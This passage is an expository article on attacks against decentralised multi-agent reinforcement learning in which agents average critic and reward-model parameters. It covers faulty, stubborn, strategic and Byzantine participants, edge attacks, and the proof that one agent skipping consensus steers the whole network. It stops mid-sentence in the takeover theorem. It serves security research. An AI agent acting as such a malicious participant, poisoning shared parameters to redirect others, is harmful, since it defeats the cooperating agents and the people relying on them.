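# Security of decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents share parameters with malicious participants

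## How agents learn a common objective by exchanging parameters

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Cooperative agents seek a high reward for the group as a whole, and in the decentralised version they do this without a central computer. Each agent exchanges parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its current estimates, with a few neighbours on a communication network. It then averages the parameters it receives with its own. Over many rounds, this averaging spreads what each agent has experienced through the whole network. It also lets every participant, including a malicious one, influence the estimates of all the others.

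Most security work in this area starts from an algorithm that Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018). They designed it for systems such as sensor networks, unmanned vehicles and power grids, where a central controller may not exist or may cost too much to install. We assume for now that every agent is honest, meaning that it follows the agreed learning and averaging rules.

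### The networked Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues extend this model to $N$ agents on a network. At time $t$, every agent observes the same global state $s_t$. Agent $i$ chooses an action $a_t^i$, and the agents' choices form the joint action $a_t$, which all agents also observe. The environment moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and agent $i$ receives a reward $r_{t+1}^i$ that no other agent observes. A communication graph $\mathcal G_t$, which may change from step to step, determines which pairs of agents can exchange messages at time $t$.

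The common objective is the discounted sum of the team-average reward $\bar r$, the mean of the agents' private rewards:

$$J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r_{t+1}\Big],\qquad \bar r_{t+1}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_{t+1}^i .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps cuts its weight to about a third. The 2018 algorithm instead maximises the long-run average reward per step, so each agent must track one more quantity. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, restated it with discounting, and Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do the same.

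The problem is hard because no agent observes $\bar r$, so an agent on its own cannot learn what is best for the team. Private rewards can arise naturally, as when robots work in separate regions and each receives a reward for its own region. They can also be a design choice. The review *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a designer who gives each agent only part of the reward function so that no single agent knows the full design criterion.

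In this model, only information about rewards is limited. Each agent sees the complete state and every other agent's actions, which is easy to arrange in a simulated grid but much harder in a fleet of vehicles.

### Actor, critic and temporal-difference error

The actor is the agent's parameterised policy, where $\pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i)$ is the probability that agent $i$, with parameters $\theta^i$, chooses action $a^i$ in state $s$. The critic $V(s;v)$ estimates the discounted reward that will follow from state $s$ if all agents keep their current policies. Either can be a neural network, but the convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues applies only to a linear critic, $V(s;v)=\phi(s)^\top v$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state.

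Both learn from the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's forecast before a step with the forecast after it:

$$\delta_t=\bar r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1};v)-V(s_t;v).$$

Suppose the critic estimated the old state's value at 10, the step gave a reward of 2, and the critic estimates the new state's value at 9. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error is $2+8.1-10=0.1$, so the step went slightly better than predicted. The critic then raises its estimate for the old state a little, and the actor makes the action it took a little more likely.

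The reason this improves the policy is that, when $V$ is accurate, the average of $\delta_t$ for a given state and joint action equals the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking joint action $a$ in state $s$, so the advantage measures how much better $a$ is than what the policies do there on average. The actor of agent $i$ moves in the direction

$$\mathbb E\big[\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i)\big].$$

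The agents choose their actions independently once they have seen the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual action probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Agent $i$ therefore needs only the gradient of its own term, which it can compute alone. It cannot compute the team's advantage alone, because that depends on $\bar r$. In this method, agents communicate only to obtain that advantage.

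### One round of the consensus actor-critic

Besides its actor $\theta^i$ and critic $v^i$, each agent keeps a reward model $\bar r(s,a;\lambda^i)$, which has parameters $\lambda^i$ and estimates the team-average reward. In the linear case, $\bar r(s,a;\lambda^i)=f(s,a)^\top\lambda^i$, where $f(s,a)$ is a vector of features of the state and joint action. One round of Algorithm 2 of Zhang and colleagues, in its discounted form with linear models, runs as follows.

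1. Agent $i$ observes the new state, the joint action and its private reward. It works out the discounted change in its critic's forecast, $D_t^i=\big(\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^\top v_t^i$, and computes two errors from the reward:
$$\delta_t^i=r_{t+1}^i+D_t^i,\qquad \varepsilon_t^i=r_{t+1}^i-f(s_t,a_t)^\top\lambda_t^i.$$
2. It takes a small local step on the critic and the reward model, with step size $\alpha_{v,t}$:
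$$\tilde v_t^i=v_t^i+\alpha_{v,t}\,\delta_t^i\,\phi(s_t),\qquad \tilde\lambda_t^i=\lambda_t^i+\alpha_{v,t}\,\varepsilon_t^i\,f(s_t,a_t).$$
3. It updates its actor, with a smaller step size $\alpha_{\theta,t}$, from an estimate of the team's temporal-difference error:
$$\Delta_t^i=f(s_t,a_t)^\top\lambda_t^i+D_t^i,\qquad \theta_{t+1}^i=\theta_t^i+\alpha_{\theta,t}\,\Delta_t^i\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t;\theta_t^i).$$
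4. It sends $\tilde v_t^i$ and $\tilde\lambda_t^i$ to its neighbours.
5. In the consensus step it replaces both vectors by weighted averages of its own and its neighbours', where $c_t(i,j)$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, and is zero for agents that are not neighbours:
$$v_{t+1}^i=\sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde v_t^j,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}^i=\sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde\lambda_t^j .$$

Each agent computes two temporal-difference errors, $\delta_t^i$ from its private reward and $\Delta_t^i$ from the modelled team reward. The critic can learn from $\delta_t^i$ because, according to Lee and Panagou, the consensus step compensates for the local steps' bias with respect to the team objective. The actor has no such correction, because agents do not share or average their actor parameters $\theta^i$. A policy trained on $\delta_t^i$ would favour agent $i$'s own reward. Agents therefore learn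 a reward model so that the actor can use $\Delta_t^i$ instead.

Agents can fit a model of the team-average reward even though each sees only its own reward. This works because the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them, as 5 does for 0, 12 and 3. Likewise, the parameters $\lambda$ that minimise the total squared error against all agents' private rewards also best fit the average reward. Each agent can work on its own term of this total, and the consensus step adds the terms up.

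This method requires the agents to use the same features. If the third entry of $v^i$ belonged to a different feature from the third entry of $v^j$, their average would be meaningless. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta list this among the method's requirements. They also note that agents don't need to observe each other's actions if the reward model depends only on the state.

### Why parameters travel and rewards stay

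A parameter vector is usually larger than a reward, which is a single number, but it only has to reach an agent's neighbours at each step. To compute $\bar r_{t+1}$ exactly, every agent would need every other agent's reward for that time step, so a sparse network would have to relay all the rewards to every agent before learning could continue. *QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) objects to sending them all to a central point instead, because the agents may lack the energy and the channel may lack the capacity. Parameters summarise everything an agent has learned so far, so a neighbour can use them immediately, mix them with its own and pass the mixture on at the next step.

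Privacy is the other argument. Nobody transmits a reward or a policy, and Zhang and colleagues observe that the estimate of the average reward does not reveal any individual's reward function. The protection is thinner than it sounds. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that once neighbours agree on their parameters, agent $i$ can work out the error behind agent $j$'s latest local step exactly:

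$$\varepsilon_t^j=\frac{f(s_t,a_t)^\top(\tilde\lambda_t^j-\lambda_t^i)}{\alpha_{v,t}\,\lVert f(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2}.$$

Adding this error to the estimated average reward gives the agent's actual reward. For example, two neighbours might use a model with a single feature that always equals 1 and agree that the average reward is 5. If the step size is 0.1 and one of them sends 5.7, the other can divide the change of 0.7 by 0.1 to get an error of 7, then add 5 to find that the sender's reward was 12. The result is only approximate until the agents agree, which the algorithm is designed to make them do.

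Other designs do share rewards, but disguise them first. *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) describes a variant in which each agent multiplies its reward by $1+z$, where $z is random noise with mean zero, and neighbours average the noisy values over several rounds within each learning step. More noise hides the rewards better but makes the estimate of their average less reliable. *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms with Finite-Time Analysis* (2021) also relies on repeated local averaging and has no separate reward model. In both designs, agents don't have to learn $\lambda$, but they need extra rounds of messages.

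### Weights that count every agent equally

Whether the agents end up optimising the team's objective depends on the weights $c_t(i,j)$. These form a matrix $C_t$, in which row $i$ holds the weights agent $i$ assigns and column $j$ holds the weights agent $j$ receives. A matrix of non-negative weights is row-stochastic if each row sums to one, so every agent computes a weighted average. If each column also sums to one, the matrix is doubly stochastic, and every agent receives the same total weight. An agent can make its own row sum to one independently, but making the columns sum to one requires some coordination between agents.

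The column sums matter because of what they do to the mean over all agents. After a consensus step with doubly stochastic weights,

$$\frac1N\sum_i v_{t+1}^i=\frac1N\sum_j\Big(\sum_i c_t(i,j)\Big)\tilde v_t^j=\frac1N\sum_j\tilde v_t^j ,$$

so the averaging moves the agents closer together and leaves their mean where it was. Only the local steps move the mean. With a linear critic those steps are linear in both the parameters and the rewards, and their average is

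$$\bar v_{t+1}=\bar v_t+\alpha_{v,t}\big(\bar r_{t+1}+\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})^\top\bar v_t-\phi(s_t)^\top\bar v_t\big)\,\phi(s_t),$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the mean of the agents' critic parameters. This is precisely the update that a single learner would make if it could see the team-average reward. The same holds for the reward model.

As an example, suppose three agents are connected in a line, A–B–C, in an environment with one state, where A always receives a reward of 0, B receives 12 and C receives 3. Each agent's reward model is a single number that starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The agents can get balanced weights from the Metropolis rule, one of the choices that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Under this rule, two neighbours give each other the weight $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the larger of their two numbers of neighbours, and each agent keeps the remainder for itself. Here each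 pair of neighbours uses a weight of $1/3$, and A and C keep $2/3$ for themselves. A newcomer might instead have every agent take a plain average of its own value and its neighbours', which gives unbalanced weights.

| Agent | Private reward | After local step | After balanced averaging | After plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 12 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
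| Mean | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.617 |

Balanced averaging keeps the mean at 0.5, but plain averaging raises it because A and C each give B half their weight, while B gives each of them a third. If the three continue with balanced weights and a constant step size, they settle at 4.75, 5 and 5.25. Their mean equals the team-average reward, and the remaining spread reflects each agent's pull towards its own reward. As the step size shrinks, all three converge to 5. With plain averaging and a shrinking step size, they converge to 6 instead.

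Lin, Gupta and Liu (2021), in *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Distributed Linear Stochastic Approximation*, proved the general rule for linear updates of this kind, with agents averaging before they take the local step. If the weights are fixed and row-stochastic, and information can travel from any agent to any other, the agents agree on the solution for a weighted mix of their objectives. Each agent's share of the mix is its entry in $\pi$, the left eigenvector of $C$ that satisfies $\pi^\top C=\pi^\top$ and whose entries sum to one. Plain averaging on the line gives shares of $2/7$, $3/7$ and $2/7$, and indeed $\tfrac37\cdot12+\tfrac27\cdot3=6$. Doubly stochastic weights give every agent a share of $1/N$, but weights that are only row-stochastic can give very uneven shares. An agent that gives weight 1 to itself while others keep listening to it ends up with all the influence, and Figura,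 Kosaraju and Gupta turned this weakness into an attack.

Zhang and colleagues' proof requires each row of the matrix of mixing weights to sum to one at every step, but the columns need to do so only on average over the randomness of the network. This allows schemes such as broadcast gossip, in which one randomly chosen agent transmits its parameters and its neighbours move theirs towards them. Each broadcast favours the sender, but the agents' influence evens out over time as they all get to transmit. Even this average balance may be unachievable on networks with one-way links, and Lin and colleagues instead use a correction called push-sum. Each agent keeps an extra number that starts at 1 and is mixed in the same way as the parameters. Dividing the parameters by this number cancels the excess influence of well-connected agents, provided that each agent knows how many others receive its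 messages.

### A fast critic and a slow actor

The critic estimates the value of the present policies, and every actor update changes them. If actors moved as quickly as critics, the critics would always be estimating something that had just ceased to be true. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the actor's step size shrink faster:

$$\sum_t\alpha_{v,t}=\sum_t\alpha_{\theta,t}=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\big(\alpha_{v,t}^2+\alpha_{\theta,t}^2\big)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\alpha_{\theta,t}}{\alpha_{v,t}}\to0 .$$

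The infinite sums let the parameters move as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares makes random errors die out. Step sizes of $t^{-0.6}$ for the critic and $t^{-0.9}$ for the actor meet all three conditions. The critic's step size is about eight times the actor's after a thousand updates and about sixty-three times after a million, so the policies are nearly constant on the critic's time scale. Practitioners often get a similar effect by running several critic updates before each actor update.

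The proof follows the same division. Hold the policies fixed, and under linear approximation and the conditions on the weights, the critics and reward models of all agents converge with probability one to common values $v_\theta$ and $\lambda_\theta$, the unique solutions of

$$\mathbb E\big[f(s,a)\,(\bar r(s,a)-f(s,a)^\top\lambda_\theta)\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb E\big[\phi(s)\,(\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\,\phi(s')^\top v_\theta-\phi(s)^\top v_\theta)\big]=0,$$

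where $s'$ is the state after $s$ and the averages run over the states and actions that the policies produce. At these values the remaining errors no longer correlate with any feature, so the local steps cancel out on average. Only $\bar r$ appears in the equations, with no trace of who received which reward. These values are the attack-free limit, against which later work measures the damage that an attack does.

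The guarantee is weaker for the actors. Their policies converge to a point that is near a local optimum of the team objective if the linear models fit well, but may not be if they fit badly. The 2018 proof does not extend to neural networks, and temporal-difference learning with non-linear models can fail to converge even for a single agent. Lee and Panagou report that a later fully distributed algorithm with non-linear models is guaranteed to converge in the limit. Researchers also use parameter exchange with neural networks in practice. For example, *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) adapts a deep actor-critic method so that agents with continuous actions share critic parameters over a communication network during training.

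### QD-learning, the tabular counterpart

The idea of learning a team objective by averaging with neighbours is older than the consensus actor-critic. In the QD-learning of Kar and colleagues each agent keeps a table with one entry $Q^i_{s,a}$ for every state and action, and the entries estimate long-run cost, which the agents want to keep low. When the pair $(s,a)$ occurs and state $s'$ follows, agent $i$ changes that entry to

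$$Q^i_{s,a}-\beta\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\big(Q^i_{s,a}-Q^j_{s,a}\big)+\alpha\Big(g^i+\gamma\min_{a'}Q^i_{s',a'}-Q^i_{s,a}\Big),$$

where $g^i$ is the agent's private cost and $\mathcal N_i$ its set of neighbours. The term with $\beta$ pulls the agent towards its neighbours, and the term with $\alpha$ brings in its own new experience. The pull is balanced by construction: whatever the difference between two neighbours adds to one of them it takes from the other. Both weights shrink over time, $\alpha$ faster than $\beta$, so that agreement eventually wins over private experience. The agents do not act in this model. A remote controller does, such as the thermostat of a building in which the agents are temperature sensors. If every pair of state and action keeps recurring and the network is connected on average, all the tables converge with probability one to the optimal table for the network-average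 cost. That is a stronger result than the actor-critic offers, and the table is the price. In the test problem of Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, five agents on a six-by-six grid with five moves each, there are about 60 million states and 3,125 joint actions, so every agent would need a table of some 189 billion entries.

### What else goes by the name of parameter sharing

Much of the wider literature, including *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses "parameter sharing" to mean that several agents share the same policy network. This suits agents that have the same observations and actions. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) recommends it for simple interactions, because every agent's experience trains the same policy. It also warns that the agents will behave identically, which can hurt on tasks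 that need complex coordination. The usual remedy is to add an identifier to each agent's observation. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses parameter sharing for an entire population, with one small network of 96 hidden units choosing every agent's actions and learning from a common store of all their experience.

An arrangement like that has a single set of parameters, with no neighbours and no consensus step. The consensus actor-critic has $N$ separate copies of the critic and the reward model, which coincide only in the limit, and $N$ policies that stay different and private. Learning through a central server, as in federated learning, resembles it more closely because agents keep their data and send parameters, but the server receives and combines everyone's parameters, while an agent in a decentralised network receives only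 its neighbours' messages.

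## What a malicious participant can do

The consensus actor-critic algorithm does not check whether agents follow its rules. An agent receives only the parameters of a neighbour's critic, so it cannot see which rewards the neighbour used or whether the neighbour did any averaging before computing them. A malicious participant can exploit this in several ways, which differ in how much it must know and how many rules it breaks.

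### From the faulty agent to the Byzantine agent

The simplest attacker that Figura, Lin and colleagues simulate is a faulty agent, which sends the same parameter values at every step. It never updates its critic or reward model, or averages their parameters with those it receives, but it still learns how to act from its private reward and frozen critic. This attack requires no knowledge of the task or the other agents, and a bug could cause the same behaviour without anyone intending harm.

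A stubborn agent ("greedy" in the papers) takes the same local learning steps as an honest agent and sends the results, but it skips the consensus step and so ignores what it receives. A stubborn agent $j$ therefore has mixing weight $c_t(j,j)=1$. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta study a network with one such agent, which sends the same values to all its neighbours. It needs to know only what any honest agent knows: the state, the joint action, its own reward and the shared features. The next section contains a proof that skipping the consensus step is enough to redirect the whole network.

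A strategic agent also ignores its neighbours' parameters, but it tries to lower their returns as well as raise its own. It sends them a critic and reward model trained on the negative of the honest agents' mean reward, so an honest agent that uses these models learns to earn as little as possible. It keeps a separate critic, trained on its true reward, for its own decisions. The attack requires knowing the honest agents' private rewards, and Figura, Lin and colleagues assume the attacker has global knowledge of the problem. This assumption is perhaps less generous than it looks, because neighbours that agree on their parameters can work out each other's rewards from the messages.

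The most powerful attacker is the Byzantine agent. The term comes from distributed computing, where it covers components that may fail in any way. Figura, Lin and colleagues define it as an agent that follows an arbitrary policy and sends arbitrary information, generally different for each neighbour. Lee and Panagou describe the adversary in this model as omniscient. The faulty, stubborn and strategic agents are all special cases, so a guarantee against Byzantine agents also covers them and any attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

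A Byzantine agent can make honest agents disagree by sending them different values. Suppose two honest agents both estimate the team-average reward at 5, and each gives a weight of one third to a Byzantine neighbour. If that neighbour sends 0 to one and 10 to the other, their estimates become 3.33 and 6.67. The mean of their estimates is still 5, because the two values the neighbour sent average 5.

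Some authors use "Byzantine" more narrowly. In *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024), Byzantine agents follow their assigned policy, receive true data from the environment, and lie only in the parameters they send. The paper also mentions a still weaker "Byzantine broadcast" model, in which the attacker must send the same message to every neighbour. A theorem about Byzantine agents may therefore not cover harmful actions, or an attacker that sends different messages to different neighbours.

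### Edge attacks

In an edge attack, every agent is honest, but an attacker with access to some communication links alters or deletes the messages sent over them. Lee and Panagou (2026) defined this threat in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* for agents that share tables of values, and later extended it to actor-critic methods. They state that it is weaker than the Byzantine-agent model. An edge attacker cannot act in the environment or change the parameters that the sender stores. The definition limits how many messages the attacker can corrupt, but not what it knows or when it attacks.

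That limit is $F$, which the two papers define differently. In the Q-learning paper, the attacker may corrupt $F$ links, in both directions, in each round of communication. The agents' method uses two rounds per time step, so $F=1$ allows up to four corrupted transmissions per step. In Lee and Panagou's actor-critic paper, $F$ is the total number of corrupted transmissions per time step, so $F=1$ allows only one. From here on, $F$ means the per-step total.

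An attacker that controlled all of an agent's outgoing links could make that agent look Byzantine to its neighbours, even though the agent would still be acting honestly. The attacker would need to control one transmission per neighbour at every step, so an attacker limited to two transmissions per step ($F=2$) could not sustain this against an agent with three neighbours.

### Where an attack enters the learning loop

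An attacker can interfere with the round of updates described earlier at five points. Before its local step, it can replace its private reward with any number, and the parameters it then sends are exactly those that an honest agent with that reward would have computed. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta allow their stubborn agent to do this. For both the critic and the reward model, an attacker can skip the learning and send its neighbours whatever values it wants. It can also refuse to average, and it chooses its own actions.

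| | Faulty | Stubborn | Strategic | Byzantine | Edge attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward behind the messages | None | Its own, true or invented | Minus the honest agents' mean | Anything | True |
| Critic and reward model that arrive | Constant | Fitted to its own reward | Fitted to harm the others | Anything, possibly different for each neighbour | Altered or missing |
| Averaging | Never | Never | Never | As it chooses | As agreed |
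| Actions | Serve its own reward, judged by a frozen critic | Serve its own reward | Serve its own reward, judged by a private critic | Anything | Honest |

Not every false message does damage. Suppose that an attack leaves honest agent $i$ with an error of $e(s)$ in its critic and $g(s,a)$ in its reward model. The temporal-difference error that trains its actor then changes by $g(s,a)+\gamma e(s')-e(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. On average, this shifts the actor's step by

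$$\mathbb E\big[\big(g(s,a)+\gamma\,e(s')\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i)\big].$$

The term $-e(s)$ drops out because, in any given state, the gradient of $\log\pi^i$ averages to zero over the agent's own actions. Any other error that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action cancels for the same reason. If false messages raise the estimated value of every state by 100 points, the honest agent's updates become noisier but, on average, its policy moves as before. If they do this only for states on the left of a grid, the agent learns to go left. To change behaviour, an attacker has to distort the comparison between actions, either directly through the reward model or through the critic's value estimates for the states those actions lead to.

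### The message channel and the action channel

False rewards, false parameters and a refusal to average all affect honest agents through messages. An honest agent has some control over this effect because it can discard some of the numbers it receives or give them less weight.

A malicious agent can lower honest agents' rewards through its actions in the environment, without sending false parameters, and no filter on messages can undo this harm. In the grid task of Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, each agent's reward is minus its distance from a target cell, minus the number of agents it collides with. If an attacker stays on an honest agent's target, the honest agent can enter the cell and lose a point for the collision, or stop one cell away and lose a point for the distance. Its best reward is therefore −1 per step instead of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss adds up to 10 over a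 long run, which lowers the average return of four honest agents by 2.5.

A malicious agent's actions also affect which states the honest agents visit, and so what they learn. Figura, Lin and colleagues designed their defence for the messages agents exchange, and they concede that attacks made through actions are hard to resist when agents don't know each other's policies. They suggest that agents might spot an adversary by monitoring one another, but offer no method.

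### What honest agents should aim for

The original objective was to maximise the average reward of all $N$ agents, but it is unclear whether this is still the right goal when one of them is an attacker. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta keep the attacker's reward in the average, which makes sense for agents that don't know they are under attack. It is an odd objective for a defence, though, because the attacker may have invented that reward.

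Figura, Lin and colleagues replace it. They write $\pi^+$ for the joint policy of the $N^+$ honest agents, $\pi^-$ for that of the Byzantine agents, and $J^i$ for the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s private rewards. The honest agents should then find

$$\pi^+_*=\arg\max_{\pi^+}J^+(\pi^+,\pi^-),\qquad J^+(\pi^+,\pi^-)=\frac1{N^+}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+}J^i(\pi^+,\pi^-),$$

where $\mathcal N^+$ is the set of honest agents. The average leaves out the attackers' rewards, but the attackers' behaviour stays in the problem as something the honest agents must live with.

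The return that honest agents would get without the attacker may be out of reach, as it is for the agent whose target is occupied, so they do not aim for it. Trying for it anyway can leave them worse off. Suppose two robots can each lift a crate or wait. The honest robot receives a reward of 10 if both lift, −5 if it lifts alone, and 0 if it waits. Lifting is the best plan with an honest partner, but if the partner always waits, the honest robot should wait too. If the partner lifts with probability $p$, lifting earns $15p-5$ on average, so it is better than waiting only when $p$ is above one third.

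This objective is to find the best response to the attacker's actual behaviour, not a policy that is safe against the worst the attacker could do. The best response stays fixed only if the attacker's behaviour settles down. The convergence proof of Figura, Lin and colleagues therefore assumes that every Byzantine agent's policy converges and changes more slowly than the honest agents' critics learn.

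Other threat models lead to other targets. Hairi and colleagues ask honest agents only to estimate the value of a given policy, which the Byzantine agents also follow, so the target is the honest agents' average reward under that policy. Under an edge attack, no agent acts maliciously and no agent's reward needs to be left out, so Lee and Panagou can aim for the attack-free limit, which includes all $N$ rewards. Two defences may therefore both be rightly called "resilient" but offer quite different guarantees.

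### Outsiders, and attacks on trained policies

Training a stubborn agent on an invented reward resembles reward poisoning, in which an outsider tampers with an honest agent's reward signal. However, a poisoned agent still averages its parameters with those of other agents. In the earlier example, the three agents' rewards of 0, 12 and 3 give a team average of 5. If an outsider changes A's reward from 0 to 30, the network converges to 15, because A's reward has only a third of the influence. If A is stubborn and trains on an invented reward of 30, the network converges to 30. An outsider would have to raise A's reward to 75 to get the same result.

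Papers use different terms for these attacks. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "data poisoning" for all training-time attacks, in which an adversary steers the agents towards a policy of its choice as they learn. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta limit the idea to outsiders who change data or rewards, which excludes their malicious participant. Hairi and colleagues call false parameters "local model poisoning". Under all of these definitions, the stubborn agent attacks during training.

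Execution-time attacks (also called test-time attacks) begin after learning ends, and mostly work by manipulating what agents observe or how they act. For example, *SAJA* (2025) trained its standard target policies for two million time steps before attacking them. The most effective execution-time attacks often assume that the attacker knows the policies' weights, which a stubborn agent doesn't need.

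Once training ends, agents no longer need to exchange critics and reward models, so the message channel closes, but a Byzantine agent can still use the action channel. It can behave one way until the honest agents have fixed their policies, then behave differently. The honest agents' objective above applies only to training, so it does not protect against this.

*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also studies malicious insiders, but in groups of language models, where the insider sends misleading messages in ordinary language instead of parameters. This insider tries to stop the others from agreeing, whereas a stubborn agent succeeds when the others all agree with it.

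### Borderline cases

An agent with an unusual reward is honest as long as it follows the rules, but its neighbours may still distrust it. In the example above, B's reward of 12 is far from the others' 0 and 3, so a defence that distrusts outliers might exclude it and change the average from 5 to 1.5. Neighbours can just as easily trust an attacker, since it can behave exactly like an honest agent with an unusual reward. Hairi and colleagues base an impossibility proof on this. The Byzantine agent in their proof obeys every rule, so the other agents cannot tell from its messages that its reward should not count.

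A selfish agent that never lies about its reward can still be an attacker. If it refuses to average its parameters with its neighbours', it is a stubborn agent, and the parameters it sends are accurate estimates of its own expected return, which its neighbours mistake for estimates of the team's. Another selfish agent might average as agreed but train its actor on its private reward. Its messages would follow the protocol, and with linear models the critics would still converge to the team's values for the policies in use. But it would break the agreed learning rule, and any harm would come through its actions, which a filter on parameters cannot detect.

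An agent whose link drops still counts as honest, whatever caused the failure. The effect on learning depends on whether the link fails in one direction or both. In the first round of the earlier example, A, B and C hold 0, 1.2 and 0.3 after their local steps, with a mean of 0.5. If the link between A and B fails in both directions and each keeps the unused weight for itself, averaging gives 0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the mean is still 0.5. If only B's message to A is lost, averaging gives 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and the mean falls to 0.37. Occasional two-way failures therefore only slow agreement, while one-way losses also reduce the sender's influence.

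The original model allows for random failures, but its convergence proof requires the mixing weights to be independent of the rewards, given what has happened so far. An attacker can violate this condition by deleting messages only when particular rewards occur, or it can cut A off permanently.

The effect of a missing message also depends on how the receiver handles it. In the algorithm of Hairi and colleagues, an agent that receives nothing from a neighbour fills in a default value. If the link stays down, the receiver can't distinguish an honest neighbour from a faulty agent that always sends the same number. Figura, Lin and colleagues note that Byzantine agents can represent attacks on communication channels, which would let their defence cover this case. But their objective averages only over agents outside the Byzantine set, so an honest agent with a bad link would no longer count toward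 the team's objective.

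## Why one agent that ignores the group can redirect it

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta proved that one agent can make every agent in a network learn to maximise that agent's reward instead of the team's, just by skipping the consensus step. This happens because of how averaging works, which is easiest to see without any learning.

### Averaging with an agent that never moves

Suppose three agents each hold a single number and can all hear one another. Two honest agents start at 0 and a stubborn agent starts at 1. In each round, an honest agent replaces its number with the average of all three, so every number gets a weight of $1/3$. The stubborn agent keeps its 1. The honest agents' values then run

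$$0,\quad \tfrac13,\quad \tfrac59,\quad \tfrac{19}{27},\quad \tfrac{65}{81},\quad\dots\;\to\;1 .$$

Each round removes a third of the remaining gap, which falls below 0.02 after ten rounds. If the third agent had been honest, all three would have settled on $1/3$ after one round.

Adding honest agents slows the convergence to the stubborn agent's value but does not prevent it. With 99 honest agents and equal weights of $1/100$, the gap shrinks by one per cent per round and halves about every 69 rounds, so it still goes to zero. The stubborn agent also does not need a link to every other agent. In a chain of agents, its neighbour moves towards 1, the next agent moves towards that neighbour, and so on. The chain can settle only when all its agents hold the same number, which must be the stubborn agent's because that number never changes.

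*Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves a general version of this for agents that each have a private cost function and search for the number that minimises the average cost. In every round, each agent averages its number with its neighbours' and then takes a small step that lowers its own cost. If one agent never changes its number, all the others converge to that number. The proof requires a path of links from the attacker to each honest agent, and step sizes that shrink to zero.

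### Why the honest agents' experience drains away

In a learning network, honest agents also take local steps based on their own rewards, and one might expect those steps to hold the attacker off. To see why they don't, let the three numbers be reward models with a single feature that always equals 1. The two honest agents always receive a reward of 0 and the stubborn agent always receives 1, so the team-average reward is $1/3$. With step size $\alpha$, an honest agent's local step multiplies its number $x$ by $1-\alpha$. The consensus step then gives

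$$x\leftarrow\tfrac23(1-\alpha)\,x+\tfrac13,\qquad\text{which stops changing at}\qquad x=\frac{1}{1+2\alpha}.$$

As the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the honest agents move from 0.83 to 0.98 to 0.998. The consensus actor-critic needs shrinking step sizes to make random errors die out, but smaller steps also weaken the honest agents' resistance to the agent that ignores the group.

When an honest agent's local step changes its number, the next consensus step should pass a third of that change to each of the three agents. The stubborn agent ignores its share, so that third is lost. Each later round loses a third of what remains. At any time, the network therefore retains the effect of only the honest agents' last few local steps, and these become tiny as $\alpha$ shrinks.

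The stubborn agent keeps the full effect of its own updates because it never averages its parameters with those of other agents. Its steps also become tiny, but the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the accumulated updates can move its parameters as far as its rewards require.

The stubborn agent's column of mixing weights now sums to $5/3$, and each honest agent's column sums to $2/3$. In the attack-free case, every column summed to 1, which preserved the agents' mean. The rows still sum to 1, so the averaging looks normal to an honest agent.

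### The takeover theorem

The theorem of Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta makes the same claim for critics and reward models. Call the stubborn agent $j$ and hold all the policies fixed. The theorem assumes that $j$ is the only attacker, that all agents use linear models with the same features, and that rewards stay within fixed bounds. Then, with probability one, every agent's reward model and critic converge to common values $\lambda_\theta^j$ and $v_\theta^j$, the unique solutions of

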